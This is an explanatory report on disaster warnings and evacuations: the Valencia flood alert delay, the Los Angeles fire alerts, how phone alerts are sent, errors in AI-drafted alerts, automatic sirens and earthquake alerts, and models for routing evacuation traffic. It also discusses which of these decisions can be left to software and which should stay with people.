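Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its highest level, at about 7:30 that morning. The University of Valencia had already cancelled the day's classes. Inland, more than 700 millimetres of rain fell in one town within a day. Around noon a gauge in the Poyo ravine, a usually dry channel that runs through the suburbs south of the city, measured a flow of 264 cubic metres a second, and the regional emergency centre alerted the towns along it. The flow then dropped below 30, and the river basin authority reported the fall by email soon after 4 p.m. It next emailed about the ravine at 6:43 p.m., reporting a flow of almost 1,700, and the flood destroyed the gauge minutes later.

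The readings in between were on the authority's public website. The regional government says the authority should have raised the alarm, and the authority replies that anyone could see the data.

The regional government held the power to alert the public and had called an emergency coordination committee for 5 p.m. The committee spent much of its time on a dam, on another river, that engineers feared might fail. Its members also debated the wording of an alert and whether they could legally confine people to their homes. The regional president, Carlos Mazón, had been at a long lunch and arrived after eight. The alert reached phones at 8:11 p.m. and told people to avoid any travel in the province.

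By then water had been pouring for more than an hour through several towns, some of which had seen hardly any rain. Many residents had gone down to their garages to save their cars. About 230 people died in the province.

The investigating judge in the flooded town of Catarroja said the alert was late and its content wrong. She reasoned that nobody could have prevented the damage to property but that the deaths were avoidable. In March 2025 she named Salomé Pradas, the former regional minister for emergencies, and Pradas's former deputy as formal suspects in a negligent homicide inquiry. Mazón announced his resignation that November after a year of protests.

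An evacuation order would have been the wrong message by that evening, because the roads were the most dangerous place to be. People needed to be told to go upstairs and stay out of garages. Going upstairs takes a minute or two and no vehicle, so the clearance time in the formula is close to zero.

### Where software could have saved time

The Altadena records allow a rough account of where the time went in the last stretch before the order.

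| Step | Time taken | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From a satellite map with the hottest part of the fire heading west (1:07 a.m.) to the radio report (2:18) | 71 minutes | Getting the maps to the command post, with software that flags a change of direction |
| Choosing zones and passing on the list (2:18 to about 3:00) | 42 minutes | Software that proposes zones on a shared map |
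| Preparing and sending the order (3:00 to 3:25) | 25 minutes | Letting the command post send it directly |
| Delivery to phones | 5½ minutes on average, 14 at most | Little |

Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* quotes the delivery times from the vendor, Genasys. The satellite maps came from FireGuard, a National Guard programme that produces a map every 15 to 45 minutes. Commanders did not have these maps that night, and the time a map took to arrive would have to be subtracted from the 71 minutes.

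AI would have helped most by watching several streams of data at once. A weather station recorded the wind shifting into line with one of the canyons above Altadena at 11:20 p.m., four hours before the order. Emergency callers had been reporting fire west of Lake Avenue since 10:50, though damage inspectors found no burned buildings at those first locations. Between 1 and 2 a.m. the operations chief received a new request for help at a specific address every two minutes on average. Nobody can plot thirty addresses on a map while also deciding which of them gets an engine, but software could have plotted them and shown the commander that the calls were moving west.

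Predicting where the fire would go is a less promising use of AI. Citygate points out that the spread models available to fire agencies work in vegetation but not among houses, and that analysts have to correct them with fresh observations. That night, those would have had to come from aircraft, which were grounded. An AI model trained on other fires would have had the same shortage of observations.

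With a simple rule to alert the public whenever the water in the ravine rose above its noon level, Valencia would have sent its alert by 6:43 p.m. at the latest, 88 minutes before it did. The rule would probably also have triggered an alert at noon, when the water rose and then fell back. A model that uses radar measurements of rain to forecast river flow might have distinguished the two peaks and given more notice of the second, but agencies would have to test that on past storms before relying on it.

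Neither a gauge rule nor a model would have shortened the meeting as long as the alert had to wait for it to end.

### What a machine-issued order would risk

If software had the authority to order evacuations, officials could skip relaying information and meeting to decide. One objection is that the software would sometimes empty a city unnecessarily, and evacuations kill people. The evacuation for Hurricane Rita killed about one in every 25,000 people who left.

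The previous section's upper estimate was that an order would persuade 25,000 more people to leave. At Rita's rate, about one of them would die on the way. If the storm has a 20 percent chance of striking, the order would, on average, prevent more deaths than it causes if a strike would kill more than about one in 5,000 of those people had they stayed. Researchers estimate that around one percent of the people exposed to Katrina's floodwater in New Orleans died. For people in the path of a surge like that one, an order would be worth giving even if the chance of a strike were much lower than 20 percent.

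Evacuating people whom the water will never reach saves no lives, exposes them to the risk of dying on the road, and slows everyone else's escape. The worst thing a machine could do is therefore to order the evacuation of too wide an area. This happened with people in charge on 9 January 2025, when a warning intended for a small area near Calabasas reached millions across Los Angeles County. Software that learns from a disaster in which officials acted too late may well make the same mistake, because its developers will have penalised it for leaving people out.

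An evacuation order does little for someone who can't drive. Before giving one, officials normally check that buses, drivers and shelters are ready, a step that software tracking only the fire would leave out. On the night of the Eaton fire, evacuating one Altadena retirement home took several hours, and many residents had to be brought down flights of stairs. According to the state auditors, most of the 31 people who died in the two Los Angeles fires were over 50 or had a possible disability. Some of them would have needed in-person help however quickly the order came.

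### Automatic warnings, human orders

A compromise is to let software issue the warning and leave the order to a person. People can then pack while the official is still deciding. In the hurricane example, packing takes four hours, so if the warning goes out four hours before the order, the official can wait until 4 p.m. on Friday for a better forecast. In a fire at night, a family that the warning has already woken, and that has its shoes on, can leave within minutes of the order. Because the warning doesn't need anyone's approval, a distracted commander or a slow committee can't delay it.

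Some objections to automatic warnings are serious. People may assume a warning means an order will follow in time, and wait for one that comes too late. An official may feel less pressure to decide once a warning is out. Evidence on tornadoes suggests that people may also learn to ignore warnings if many lead to nothing. In Hurricane Irma, voluntary orders, the nearest equivalent in the phone data, hardly changed how many people left. This makes it less likely that automatic warnings would clog the roads, but the phone data can't show whether anyone used the time to prepare.

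The automatic system may also fail during the disaster. The flood swept away the Poyo gauge, and in Los Angeles power cuts and smoke may have kept some alerts from reaching phones. A rule that responds only to readings does nothing when they stop, so designers can also treat a lost signal in dangerous weather as a reason to warn. Altadena would have met that condition at 6:45 p.m., when the aircraft were grounded.

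On balance, the compromise of sending a warning first and an order later seems right for hurricanes and most wildfires. In a flash flood, the useful instruction is to go upstairs, and there is no reason to give it in two stages.

### Warning, instruction and order compared

The five questions give different answers for the three kinds of message.

| | Warning to get ready | Instruction to go upstairs in a flash flood | Order to leave |
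|---|---|---|---|
| How much time is there? | Minutes in a fire, hours in a hurricane | Minutes | Minutes in a fire, a day or more before a hurricane |
| What do errors cost? | A false alarm costs some sleep and trust; a miss costs packing time | A false alarm costs an hour or two indoors; a miss can cost many lives | A false alarm costs money, road space and some lives; a miss can cost many lives |
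| Can it be undone? | Yes, with a second message | Yes | Hardly, once people are on the road |
| Can a person check it quickly? | Yes, if a simple rule triggers it | Yes, from one or two gauges | Only in part, since it depends on roads, buses and shelters |
| Has anyone tested it on similar events? | Agencies can replay the rule on past fires and storms | Agencies can replay it on past gauge records | There is very little to test it on |

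Agencies could safely delegate the first two, with a person monitoring the system and able to step in. A named official should still make the decision to order people to leave. In a hurricane that official has hours to think, but in a fast fire there may be only a few minutes, so software should show the proposed zones on a map with the reason for each, and make it as easy to add or remove a zone as to accept the list. If nobody answers within, say, five minutes, the system should call a named deputy and, at the same time, send a stronger warning to those zones, telling people that fire is close and not to wait for an order.

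## Writing and sending the alert

Once an official has decided to warn people or order them to leave, someone has to write the message, mark on a map who should get it, and press send. On the night of the Eaton fire, this took Los Angeles County staff about 25 minutes. One employee often does all three jobs in the same program, but the jobs go wrong in different ways, and a well-worded message can still go to the wrong place or never be sent.

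### How an alert reaches a phone

In the United States, emergency alerts to phones go through FEMA's Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). To send them, an agency signs an agreement with FEMA, trains its staff, buys compatible software and gets a digital certificate that proves its identity. States, counties, cities, tribes and the National Weather Service can do this. GAO's *Emergency Alerting* found in 2020 that parts of the country had no local access to IPAWS. A county without access has to ask the state or another authority to send the alert.

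The employee types the text and marks the area, usually by drawing a polygon on a map. The software puts both into a standard file and sends it to FEMA's servers, which check the certificate and pass the file to the phone companies. FEMA doesn't check whether the wording makes sense or the danger is real. The companies broadcast the message from the towers that cover the polygon. They don't need phone numbers, so tourists' phones get it too. Newer phones compare their location with the polygon and don't show the alert if they're outside it. Older phones show whatever the tower broadcasts, sometimes miles from the danger.

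An alert can hold up to 360 characters, or 90 on older phones, but no pictures. Because of these limits, Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress, it adds a link to a web page with a map. The Federal Communications Commission has given phone companies until December 2026 to link alerts to a map showing the danger area and the phone's position.

Some agencies can send phone alerts but don't when it matters. On 4 July 2025 a flash flood on the Guadalupe River in the Texas Hill Country killed more than 130 people. The Weather Service sent its first phone alert for Kerr County at 1:14 a.m. and others at 3:35 and 4:03, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). County officials sent no phone alerts of their own about the flash flooding. They had been reluctant to "cry wolf", according to the Associated Press report *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (Keller and Boone, 2026). *Local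 Officials Have a Powerful Tool to Warn Residents of Emergencies* (Hawes, 2025) describes the same reluctance or delay elsewhere. Unsent alerts probably cause more deaths than false ones, though they get less news coverage.

### What a good message contains

Warning researchers broadly agree that a message needs five things: who is sending it, what the danger is, where it is, what to do, and when. Here is an invented example:

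*Orr County Sheriff: Wildfire is moving toward Pine Creek, west of Mill Road. Leave now, driving south on Route 9. If you can't drive, call 911. Sent 9:10 p.m.*

That takes 158 characters, well within the longer limit. A 90-character version must leave something out, perhaps the boundary at Mill Road or the help for people without cars.

Officials often leave out more than the limit forces them to. Michele Olson, Jeannette Sutton and colleagues analysed a decade of phone alerts and found that most lacked at least one of the five elements. Jargon is another common fault. Snair, Miller and Erwin's *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* includes a simulated alert about an ammonia leak that tells everyone in the "ERZ" to begin "SIP protocols". The most important instruction is for people in the danger zone to stay indoors, but most recipients won't know that the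 abbreviations mean this.

### Tests of AI as the writer

A language model can easily fix faults like these. In a 2024 trial, the consultancy Guidehouse gave a model the five elements, the character limits, sample alerts and local hazard data, and had it point out missing information. The vendor Preppr describes a drafting tool with a separate component that flags rule violations in each draft. If that component is a language model, it can make mistakes too, but a few lines of ordinary code can count characters reliably.

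These precautions mostly concern form. A draft can contain all five elements in plain English and still direct people onto a flooded road. The quality checks for *CrisiText* (2025), a dataset for training models to write warnings, included asking a model which of two messages was calmer. Calm wording is desirable, but it does not show that the advice is right.

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) is closer to the test an agency needs, because it compares language models' guidance with real Weather Service alerts. Telling people they are safe when an alert is in force is worse than clumsy prose. The study's model calls cost about seven dollars in total, and its cases and code are public, so even a one-person office could afford a similar test.

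The evidence on public trust is thinner. In February 2025, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin ran Facebook advertisements about preparing for emergencies, some written by AI and some by people. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025) reports that the AI versions made viewers more concerned, while the human ones made them feel safer, and that people often found the AI versions more credible. The researchers thought the extra concern might be useful, since people who feel safe may not prepare. But they measured reactions such as clicks, comments and likes from people who were not deciding whether to leave home.

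An alert that AI drafts still goes out in the sheriff's name, so most recipients would never know AI wrote it. Their opinion of AI is likely to matter most after a mistake becomes public. *To run or not to run* sets out an experiment that assigns 420 people to hurricane alerts from an AI or a human source, with or without a mistake. Comparing the four groups would show whether people forgive an AI less readily than an official.

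Translation is harder because the employee on duty often can't read the result. The Weather Service used an AI system from the company Lilt, which had spent two years compiling databases in Spanish and Chinese, according to *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026). The service stopped translating its warnings on 9 April 2025, when the contract lapsed, and resumed later that month. The Texas researchers, who were building a chatbot in several languages, translated messages into English and back. The software did poorly with regional variants and words that have no English equivalent.

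Counties can avoid much of this by having fluent speakers approve templates before the season, with blanks for places and times. Templates also save most of the drafting time in English. A language model is more useful when the emergency fits no template, such as a chemical leak in the middle of a flood.

### Mistakes that reached the public

At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County staff sent an evacuation warning for the Kenneth fire, near Calabasas. They had selected the right zones, but the alert went to the whole county, nearly 10 million people. According to the Office of Rep. Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025), this happened because the software did not upload the polygon marking the target area to FEMA's system. The vendor, Genasys, blamed a network disruption. The program showed no warning that the polygon was missing, and the county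 says it knows of nothing on the screen that looked wrong.

Staff cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds, but a cancellation only stops an alert from reaching more phones. People who had already read it had to wait about 20 minutes for a correction. The wording made this worse because it announced a warning for "your area". According to FOX LA's *False wildfire alerts in LA blamed on software failure*, Garcia's report suggested naming Calabasas and Agoura Hills instead. Clear wording like this limits the harm from a wrong map, since someone reading the alert in Long Beach could have guessed it was not for them.

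Phones also kept receiving expired alerts for days. The county said phone towers sent stored messages as their power returned, while Garcia's inquiry attributed the alerts to network overload, long alert durations and messages without unique identifiers. Whatever the cause, a time in the text lets people recognise an old alert, and the county has added one to its templates.

On 3 January 2026 the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho on a map that showed nonexistent towns called "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". A generative AI tool had drawn the base map, Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’* for the Washington Post. The office deleted the post two days later, the day the newspaper asked about it. The forecast was for a modest chance of high winds, so the harm was mostly embarrassment. But the mistake shows that a person can publish an obviously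 wrong picture without noticing. Staff should take place names from a database instead of letting an image generator draw them.

When Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama had a chatbot make a graphic showing where a "sting jet" might threaten the coast. Meteorologists use that term for a narrow band of violent wind in some storms outside the tropics. The graphic was wrong, but a meteorologist noticed only after the manager had published it. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, said the manager had wanted people to focus on the risk in that county and the chatbot had done as he asked (Bittle, 2026, *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*). The manager reviewed the graphic himself and lacked the expertise to see the error, which a spelling check would not have caught.

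Bittle reports that most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, though Myers and other experts think its use is already widespread. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than a rule that allows AI drafts and requires a forecaster to review them, because people who hide their use of a tool can't easily ask a colleague to check the result.

People also send false alerts without AI. During a drill in January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency believed that a missile attack was real and sent a live alert. The software's confirmation prompt used the same wording for live alerts as for tests. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

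### Alerts that no person approves

US earthquake alerts, like Japan's, go out without a person's approval because a review would use up much of the warning time. Strong shaking spreads from an earthquake at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so it takes about 29 seconds to reach a town 100 kilometres away. If detecting the earthquake and delivering the alert together take 10 seconds, people there have 19 seconds to get under a table. If a reviewer also took 15 seconds to approve the alert, they would have 4 seconds, and in a town 70 kilometres away the alert would arrive after the strong shaking had started.

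On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system, sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but there had been no such earthquake. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) complained that phones had received the alert as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, hundreds of miles from the supposed earthquake. The Survey cancelled the alert about an hour later, according to FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen*.

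Five seismometers had seemed to agree, but USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains that three gave false readings because of faulty communications with Reno, a fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth picked up local noise in a town. Agreement between sensors is strong evidence only if they fail independently. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of a false reading at a given moment. The chance of five independent false readings at once is then one in a million billion. If three of the sensors share a link that fails just as often, the chance is one in a billion, a million times higher.

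The MyShake app's developers said in a statement reported by KQED that the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and they called the false one unprecedented. One false alert in about 171 is a good record when the result is a fright and a minute under a table. That rate doesn't count earthquakes the system missed.

River sirens can work in the same way. The best-known example is in Comfort, Texas, where the siren can go off automatically when a sensor in Cypress Creek detects high water, or firefighters can sound it. The town sits on the Guadalupe downstream of Kerr County, and everyone there survived the flood of July 2025. *A small Texas community where everyone survived flooding has sirens* (Lauer, 2025) reports that firefighters sounded the siren that day. The flood came down the river, and drought had left the creek low, so the water at the sensor may never have reached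 the trigger level.

The siren was also late. KSAT's *Comfort's decision to install sirens credited with saving lives* (2025) reports that it sounded at 10:52 a.m., seven minutes after the river peaked, though the assistant fire chief told CTIF, an international fire service association, that the decision came at around 10. By then the county had sent several phone alerts, starting before 5:30, and at about 8 had ordered people near the river to leave. Firefighters had also gone from street to street. The siren was a useful last warning for anyone who had missed the others, but it probably deserves less credit than the headlines gave it.

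Fully automatic sirens came into use on the Guadalupe the following year. River Sentry, a private company, sells campgrounds and holiday parks towers that sound a siren and flash lights when water fills their base, as it showed KSAT (2025). On 16 July 2026 six of them sounded near Ingram as the river rose. Residents and campers left, and the company told county dispatchers afterwards, according to its account in Axios' *Sirens put to work as Texas Hill Country again slammed with floods* (2026). The flood damaged or carried off three of its towers.

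Water in a tower's base is hard to mistake for anything else, so false alarms should be rare, but the warning can be short. In the 2025 flood the Guadalupe rose about 26 feet in 45 minutes at its fastest. At that rate, a tower six feet below the lowest cabin gives about ten minutes' notice. A sensor further upstream would give more notice but would be more likely to sound for water that never arrives. Someone has to decide when to sound Kerr County's own public sirens. Weeks before the 2026 flood, Texas Standard's *Kerr County has new flood sirens* reported that officials would not say what rainfall or river level would set them off. The county was still writing rules on who could sound them and when. When the flood came, three of the county's six sirens sounded, and it sent four phone alerts.

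Repeated false alarms can make people slower to respond to a siren. After a series of them in Carnation, Washington, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

The case for letting software send alerts without human approval is weaker when it interprets speech than when it relies on water measurements. Some apps use AI to summarise emergency radio traffic and notify residents. On 30 January 2026, one of them mistook a training exercise for a real commercial fire in Frederick, Colorado, and reported it, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026). A firefighter listening to the whole exchange would probably have known it was a drill.

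### Checks before sending

Ordinary software can catch many of these errors in less than a second by comparing the message with information the agency already has.

| What the software compares | Error it could have caught |
|---|---|
| The area in the outgoing file with the zones the employee selected | The Los Angeles false alert |
| Every place name with an official list | The invented Idaho towns |
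| The hazard, place and time with the current official forecast | Probably the Isaias graphic |
| The instruction with the orders in force in each zone | A message telling people to stay indoors in a zone already under an evacuation order |
| The alert with the schedule of drills | The Hawaii missile alert and the Colorado fire report |

For these checks to help, agencies would have to run them on everything they publish, not only phone alerts. The Idaho map and the Isaias graphic were social media posts.

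A check can also flag a correct alert. A tsunami warning may need to cover a whole coast, and a new street may be missing from the list of names. The software should therefore ask the employee a question instead of blocking the alert. In Hawaii, the same question appeared every time, which trains people to click through it. Genasys has added a prompt that appears when an alert is about to go to the whole county. The prompt would be better if it included numbers, such as "This will reach 10 million people; the zones you chose contain 20,000."

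### Delegating the text, the map and the send button

Drafting the text is the safest part of the alert to hand over to AI, provided that a person reads it before it is sent. Writing from scratch takes minutes that a fast fire may not allow, while reading 360 characters takes about twenty seconds. The check matters because a wrong instruction can kill. Agencies can easily test a drafting tool on past emergencies. When a sensor triggers the alert, nobody reads it first, so the software should use text that people approved beforehand, in every language the county needs.

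The choice of area is harder to check. An employee can see at once that a polygon covers the wrong town, but not whether its western edge should be three streets further out. An evacuation zone that is too small or too large can kill people, so a person should confirm the zones that software proposes, and agencies can test the software on past fires beforehand. A flood siren alerts everyone who can hear it, so its owner chose the area when installing the tower.

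Whether a machine may send an alert on its own depends on what the alert tells people to do, since nobody can take it back once people have read it. An earthquake alert tells people to get under a table for a minute and leaves no time for review, so the machine should send it. A machine should also sound a flood siren when water reaches the siren's base. A person should send an evacuation order. Some agencies may also want a second person to approve the order, but this takes time and would not have helped in Los Angeles if both people had looked at the same screen, so the second person should see the area as FEMA's servers will receive it.

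## Routing evacuation traffic

Most people who leave after an alert have to choose a road, and navigation apps, motorway signs and police officers all advise them. Unlike a storm forecast, which doesn't affect the storm, this advice changes the traffic it describes. If an app shows that a road is clear and enough drivers take it, the road becomes congested.

### Two roads and 4,000 vehicles

Suppose 4,000 vehicles have to leave a town at about the same time by one of two roads. The valley road takes 30 minutes when empty and the hill road takes 40. On either road every 100 vehicles add a minute, so with x vehicles on it:

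valley road = 30 + x/100 minutes

hill road = 40 + x/100 minutes

If 2,500 vehicles take the valley road and 1,500 take the hill road, both trips take 55 minutes. No driver can save time by switching roads, so the split is stable. Traffic engineers call this the user equilibrium, or the Wardrop equilibrium after John Wardrop, who described it in 1952.

Drivers may never reach the equilibrium if they all act on the last report. If everyone takes the valley road, the trip takes 70 minutes, while the reported time for the empty hill road is 40. The next 4,000 vehicles all take the hill road, which then takes 80 minutes, while the reported time for the valley road falls to 30, so the wave after that goes back to the valley. Every driver follows an accurate report of what has just happened but loses 15 to 25 minutes compared with the equilibrium.

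The damage depends on how many people follow the reports, so an app that does little harm when a tenth of drivers use it can cause serious jams when nearly everyone does. If only 400 of the 4,000 follow the reports and the rest divide as they would in equilibrium, the time on each road goes up and down by just four minutes.

An official who could assign every vehicle to a road would minimize total travel time by sending 2,250 through the valley and 1,750 over the hill. This split is called the system optimum. The journeys then take 52.5 and 57.5 minutes, and the average is 54.7. The hill road is five minutes slower for its 1,750 drivers, and any one of them can save almost all of that by switching. Once 250 have switched, the traffic is back at the user equilibrium.

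In this example the system optimum saves each driver an average of 19 seconds, whereas preventing the swings saves at least 15 minutes. The system optimum can save more on other networks. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, total travel time at the equilibrium can be up to a third higher than at the optimum. Before an agency asks some drivers to take slower routes, which they can easily refuse to do, it should find out how much time this would save overall. It should also consider which drivers would be delayed, because five extra minutes matter much more to a family with fire behind it than to one several miles away.

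### Traffic over time

The two-road example puts every vehicle on the road at once. In a real evacuation, people leave over many hours, and a car that sets off now will reach the junction outside town forty minutes later, among cars that left other places at other times. Dynamic traffic assignment, a family of methods dating from the late 1970s, accounts for these differences in timing.

The program divides the evacuation into short steps and starts from an estimate of how many vehicles leave each place in each step. It gives every vehicle a route and moves it at a speed that depends on how many others are on the same stretch of road. Then it compares each journey with the alternatives, shifts some vehicles to faster routes and simulates the evacuation again. It stops when hardly anyone could save time by switching routes, which is the user equilibrium for moving traffic. A planner who wants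 the system optimum can instead have the program shift vehicles wherever this lowers total travel time. During an event, staff can rerun the program every few minutes with fresh traffic counts.

The results depend on the estimate of who leaves and when, which is rough for a hurricane and poor for a wildfire. They also depend on drivers following the program's assignments.

### How accurate travel times can jam a road

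Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, found that up-to-date reports may not prevent the swings that old reports caused in the two-road example. They modelled five parallel roads between two places. Drivers see a travel time for each road and tend to choose roads with shorter times. A number called η (eta) sets how strongly they react to small differences in time.

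When the displayed travel times were accurate and current, all five roads flowed freely as long as η stayed below about 8. Above that, so many drivers chose the fastest road that it became congested, even though the five roads together could have carried more than twice the traffic that arrived.

Garjani and colleagues then worked out which displays are certain to keep traffic flowing. Besides a limit on the incoming traffic, they require that, on every road,

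rise in the displayed time per unit of added traffic < 2μ / (ηλ)

where λ is the rate at which vehicles arrive and μ measures how quickly the roads discharge extra traffic. The more strongly drivers react, and the more of them there are, the less the display may respond to what is happening on the road. In the worked example the limit is 2 × 2 / (20 × 1) = 0.2, while the real travel time on the fastest road can rise 150 times as steeply. The display that meets this condition is therefore almost constant. It is a sufficient condition, so a livelier display might also work, but nobody has a guarantee for it.

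An almost constant display will be wrong much of the time. Garjani and colleagues let the designer trade accuracy against total travel time, and found that giving accuracy a little weight made the displayed times much more credible with almost no loss of efficiency. Even with this compromise, their figures imply that drivers on the fastest road would see a time of 6 for a journey that took about 3.8. Drivers who took that road would soon notice, but the model doesn't account for this, because η stays the same however wrong the display has been.

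A display that barely changes would also be dangerous in a fire, where a road can become impassable within minutes. Giving different drivers different advice avoids both problems. In the two-road example, an app that sent five of every eight vehicles along the valley road would keep traffic at equilibrium without showing anyone a false number.

### A planner that learns who complies

*Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2026) describes a planning program that sets, every 15 minutes, what share of each group of evacuees to send by each route. In the model, drivers who ignore the advice take the route to the same destination that would be fastest on empty roads, which stands in for the route they know. The program counts how many drivers took each route, updates its estimates and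 adjusts the shares.

Guo and colleagues give each driver a probability of complying:

probability of complying = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = −0.2 − 2.0T + 1.1F + 1.0P − 0.7C

T is how much longer the recommended route takes than the default, in quarters of an hour. F is how familiar that route is, from 0 to 1, P is how well recent advice has turned out, also from 0 to 1, and C is how congested the route is. For an uncongested route with F = 0.79 and P = 0.6, typical values in the study, 78 percent of drivers comply if it is no slower than the default, and 32 percent comply if it is 15 minutes slower.

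The five numbers in the formula are unknown, so the program starts with 3,000 guesses, each a complete set of five. After every period, it gives more weight to the guesses that best predicted what drivers did. Suppose there were only two guesses, that 80 percent of drivers will comply and that 50 percent will, and both began with equal weight. If five drivers out of ten comply, that result is about nine times as likely under the lower guess, which now gets 90 percent of the weight. Advice to take the default route gives no information about compliance, because drivers end up on the same road whether they follow it or ignore it. To estimate compliance, the program has to advise some people to leave their usual route.

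Bad advice lowers P. After each period the program works out what share of the recommendations that differed from the default proved at most 5 percent slower than it, and then sets

new P = 0.8 × old P + 0.2 × that share

If every recommendation fails for three periods in a row, the planner's reputation, P, falls from 0.6 to 0.31, and compliance with an equally fast route falls from 78 to 73 percent. Even at P = 0 it would be 66 percent. In this model, a bad reputation reduces compliance much less than a slow route does. Guo and colleagues chose these numbers and did not measure them on drivers. If an app sent people towards a fire, they might well stop following its advice altogether.

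The program chooses the shares with a neural network that Guo and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a score. The score counts the hours everyone spends driving, plus 5 hours for each traveller still on the road after three hours and 20 for each still waiting to leave, so lower is better. One part of the network proposes the shares and another estimates how much will still be added to the score. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, makes the network more likely to choose shares that turned out better than expected, but limits how far it can change in one step. Each version of the network was trained on 64,000 simulated evacuations. Because the training happens before any emergency, choosing the shares on the day takes very little computing.

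Guo and colleagues first tried the method on a problem with 30 travellers, small enough to check every possible plan. Four of five training runs found the best plan. A rule that considered only the current period scored more than three times as high on the measure being minimised, because it sent everyone towards a narrow road they would not reach until two periods later.

The main test used part of the motorway network of eastern Massachusetts. Four groups, totalling about 5,300 travellers, each had three possible routes. All four default routes shared one stretch of road, where an incident could cut capacity to a fifth. A bypass took only about half a percent longer on empty roads.

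| Routing rule | Average cost (hours) | Average cost in the worst 5 percent of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 3,318 | 3,571 |
| Period-by-period rule that knows exactly how drivers respond | 3,505 | 3,770 |
| One split, calculated at the start and never changed | 3,542 | 3,807 |
| Equal shares on every route | 7,981 | 15,123 |
| No guidance | 27,020 | 64,930 |

The learned policy performed 5.3 percent better than the best alternative, even though the alternative used exact information about how drivers would respond and the learned policy had to estimate it. Most of the gain came from getting more people out within three hours, which left an average of 203 travellers on the road instead of 230. Updating the policy's estimates during the evacuation improved performance by about 3 percent.

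A fixed split of traffic between routes achieved 99 percent of the learned policy's improvement over no guidance. Equal shares did far worse, so the split needs to be calculated, but a planner could do that before the fire season and have officers enforce it with signs. Where there is an obvious bypass that nobody uses, most of the benefit seems to come from sending a sensible share of drivers there rather than from continuously adjusting that share.

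The assumptions favour the learned policy. It was trained on simulated drivers with the same coefficients as those in the test. The program receives every driver's choice within 15 minutes and error-free travel times for every road. Nobody leaves earlier or later because of the advice, and destinations never fill up. Incidents slow traffic but never close a road, and queues never block the junction behind them. These last two assumptions are the least realistic for a wildfire, as the evacuation of Lahaina shows.

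### Forecasting traffic during the Los Angeles fires

Planners also need to know how much traffic is coming, but agencies have few records of evacuations to learn from. In *A Graph Learning Approach for Network-Wide Real-Time Traffic Flow Prediction*, Rafi and Hasan (2026) examined whether a model trained only on ordinary days would still work in a fire. They trained it on hourly counts from 1,820 motorway detectors in the Los Angeles region from October to December 2024, then tested it on the 37 hours after the Palisades fire began in January 2025. The model received no information about the fires, the evacuation orders or road closures.

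The forecasts were off by an average of 155 vehicles an hour at one hour ahead and 293 at six hours ahead, compared with an average flow of about 3,650. These are good results overall, but the error was much larger on some roads. Between one and six hours ahead, it rose from 5 to 9 percent on the 405 and from 12 to 25 percent on the 210, the motorway nearest the Eaton fire.

Most of the detectors were probably too far from either fire for evacuees to change the traffic much, and a model can predict traffic there well by reproducing the daily rush hours. Rafi and Hasan compared their model with six other machine-learning models but not with the simplest forecast, the count at the same hour a week earlier, so it is hard to tell how much of its accuracy comes from predicting the evacuation. The detectors also cover only motorways. The best-known jam of 7 January was on the streets leading out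 of Pacific Palisades, where drivers abandoned their cars and a bulldozer pushed them aside to let fire engines through.

A low count of vehicles per hour can mean either an empty road or a queue that has stopped moving, so an agency needs speeds to tell them apart. A road's capacity can also fall during an evacuation. Research that Rafi and Hasan cite found that the capacity of Interstate 5 was 14 percent lower than normal during the 2020 Silverado fire. Clearance times based on normal capacity will therefore be too short.

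### Lahaina

On 8 August 2023 a wildfire destroyed much of Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, and killed 102 people. Lu, Tan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how the town's road network changed that afternoon in *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling for Wildfire Evacuation*.

| Time | Change to the roads |
|---|---|
| 1:25 p.m. | Fallen power lines block Papalaua Street |
| 2:21 p.m. | Wind blows metal roofs onto Lahainaluna Road |
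| 3:25 p.m. | Fire reaches the bypass, and officers divert the growing queue into a shopping centre |
| 4:29 p.m. | A dirt road near Keawe Street becomes passable |
| 4:35 p.m. | Fire closes part of Dickenson Street |
| 4:47 p.m. | Two roads to the south open |

Lu and colleagues model traffic as a fluid that slows as it gets denser. When a junction is too full for drivers to take their preferred road, the simulated drivers take any road that has room. The researchers searched for the split of traffic at each junction that would best move cars towards the exits. In the hours before the fire reached the bypass, optimising the split raised the number of cars that got out from 3,781 to 3,795 in light traffic, but made no difference in heavier traffic, when 8,834 got out.

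Once roads are full, the limit is the number of lanes leading out, and better routes can't change that. On the highway north, the roads feeding the exit could deliver 2,500 vehicles an hour, and each exit lane could take 1,000. So

lanes needed = 2,500 / 1,000 = 2.5

Lu and colleagues simulated an evacuation on a highway with two northbound and two southbound lanes. In heavy traffic, reversing one southbound lane between 3:25 and 4:47 p.m. let 685 more vehicles get out. That is about the same as a simple estimate, in which the third lane carries the 500 vehicles an hour that the two northbound lanes can't, or 683 in 82 minutes. Reversing the fourth lane as well added nothing, so it could stay open for incoming fire engines.

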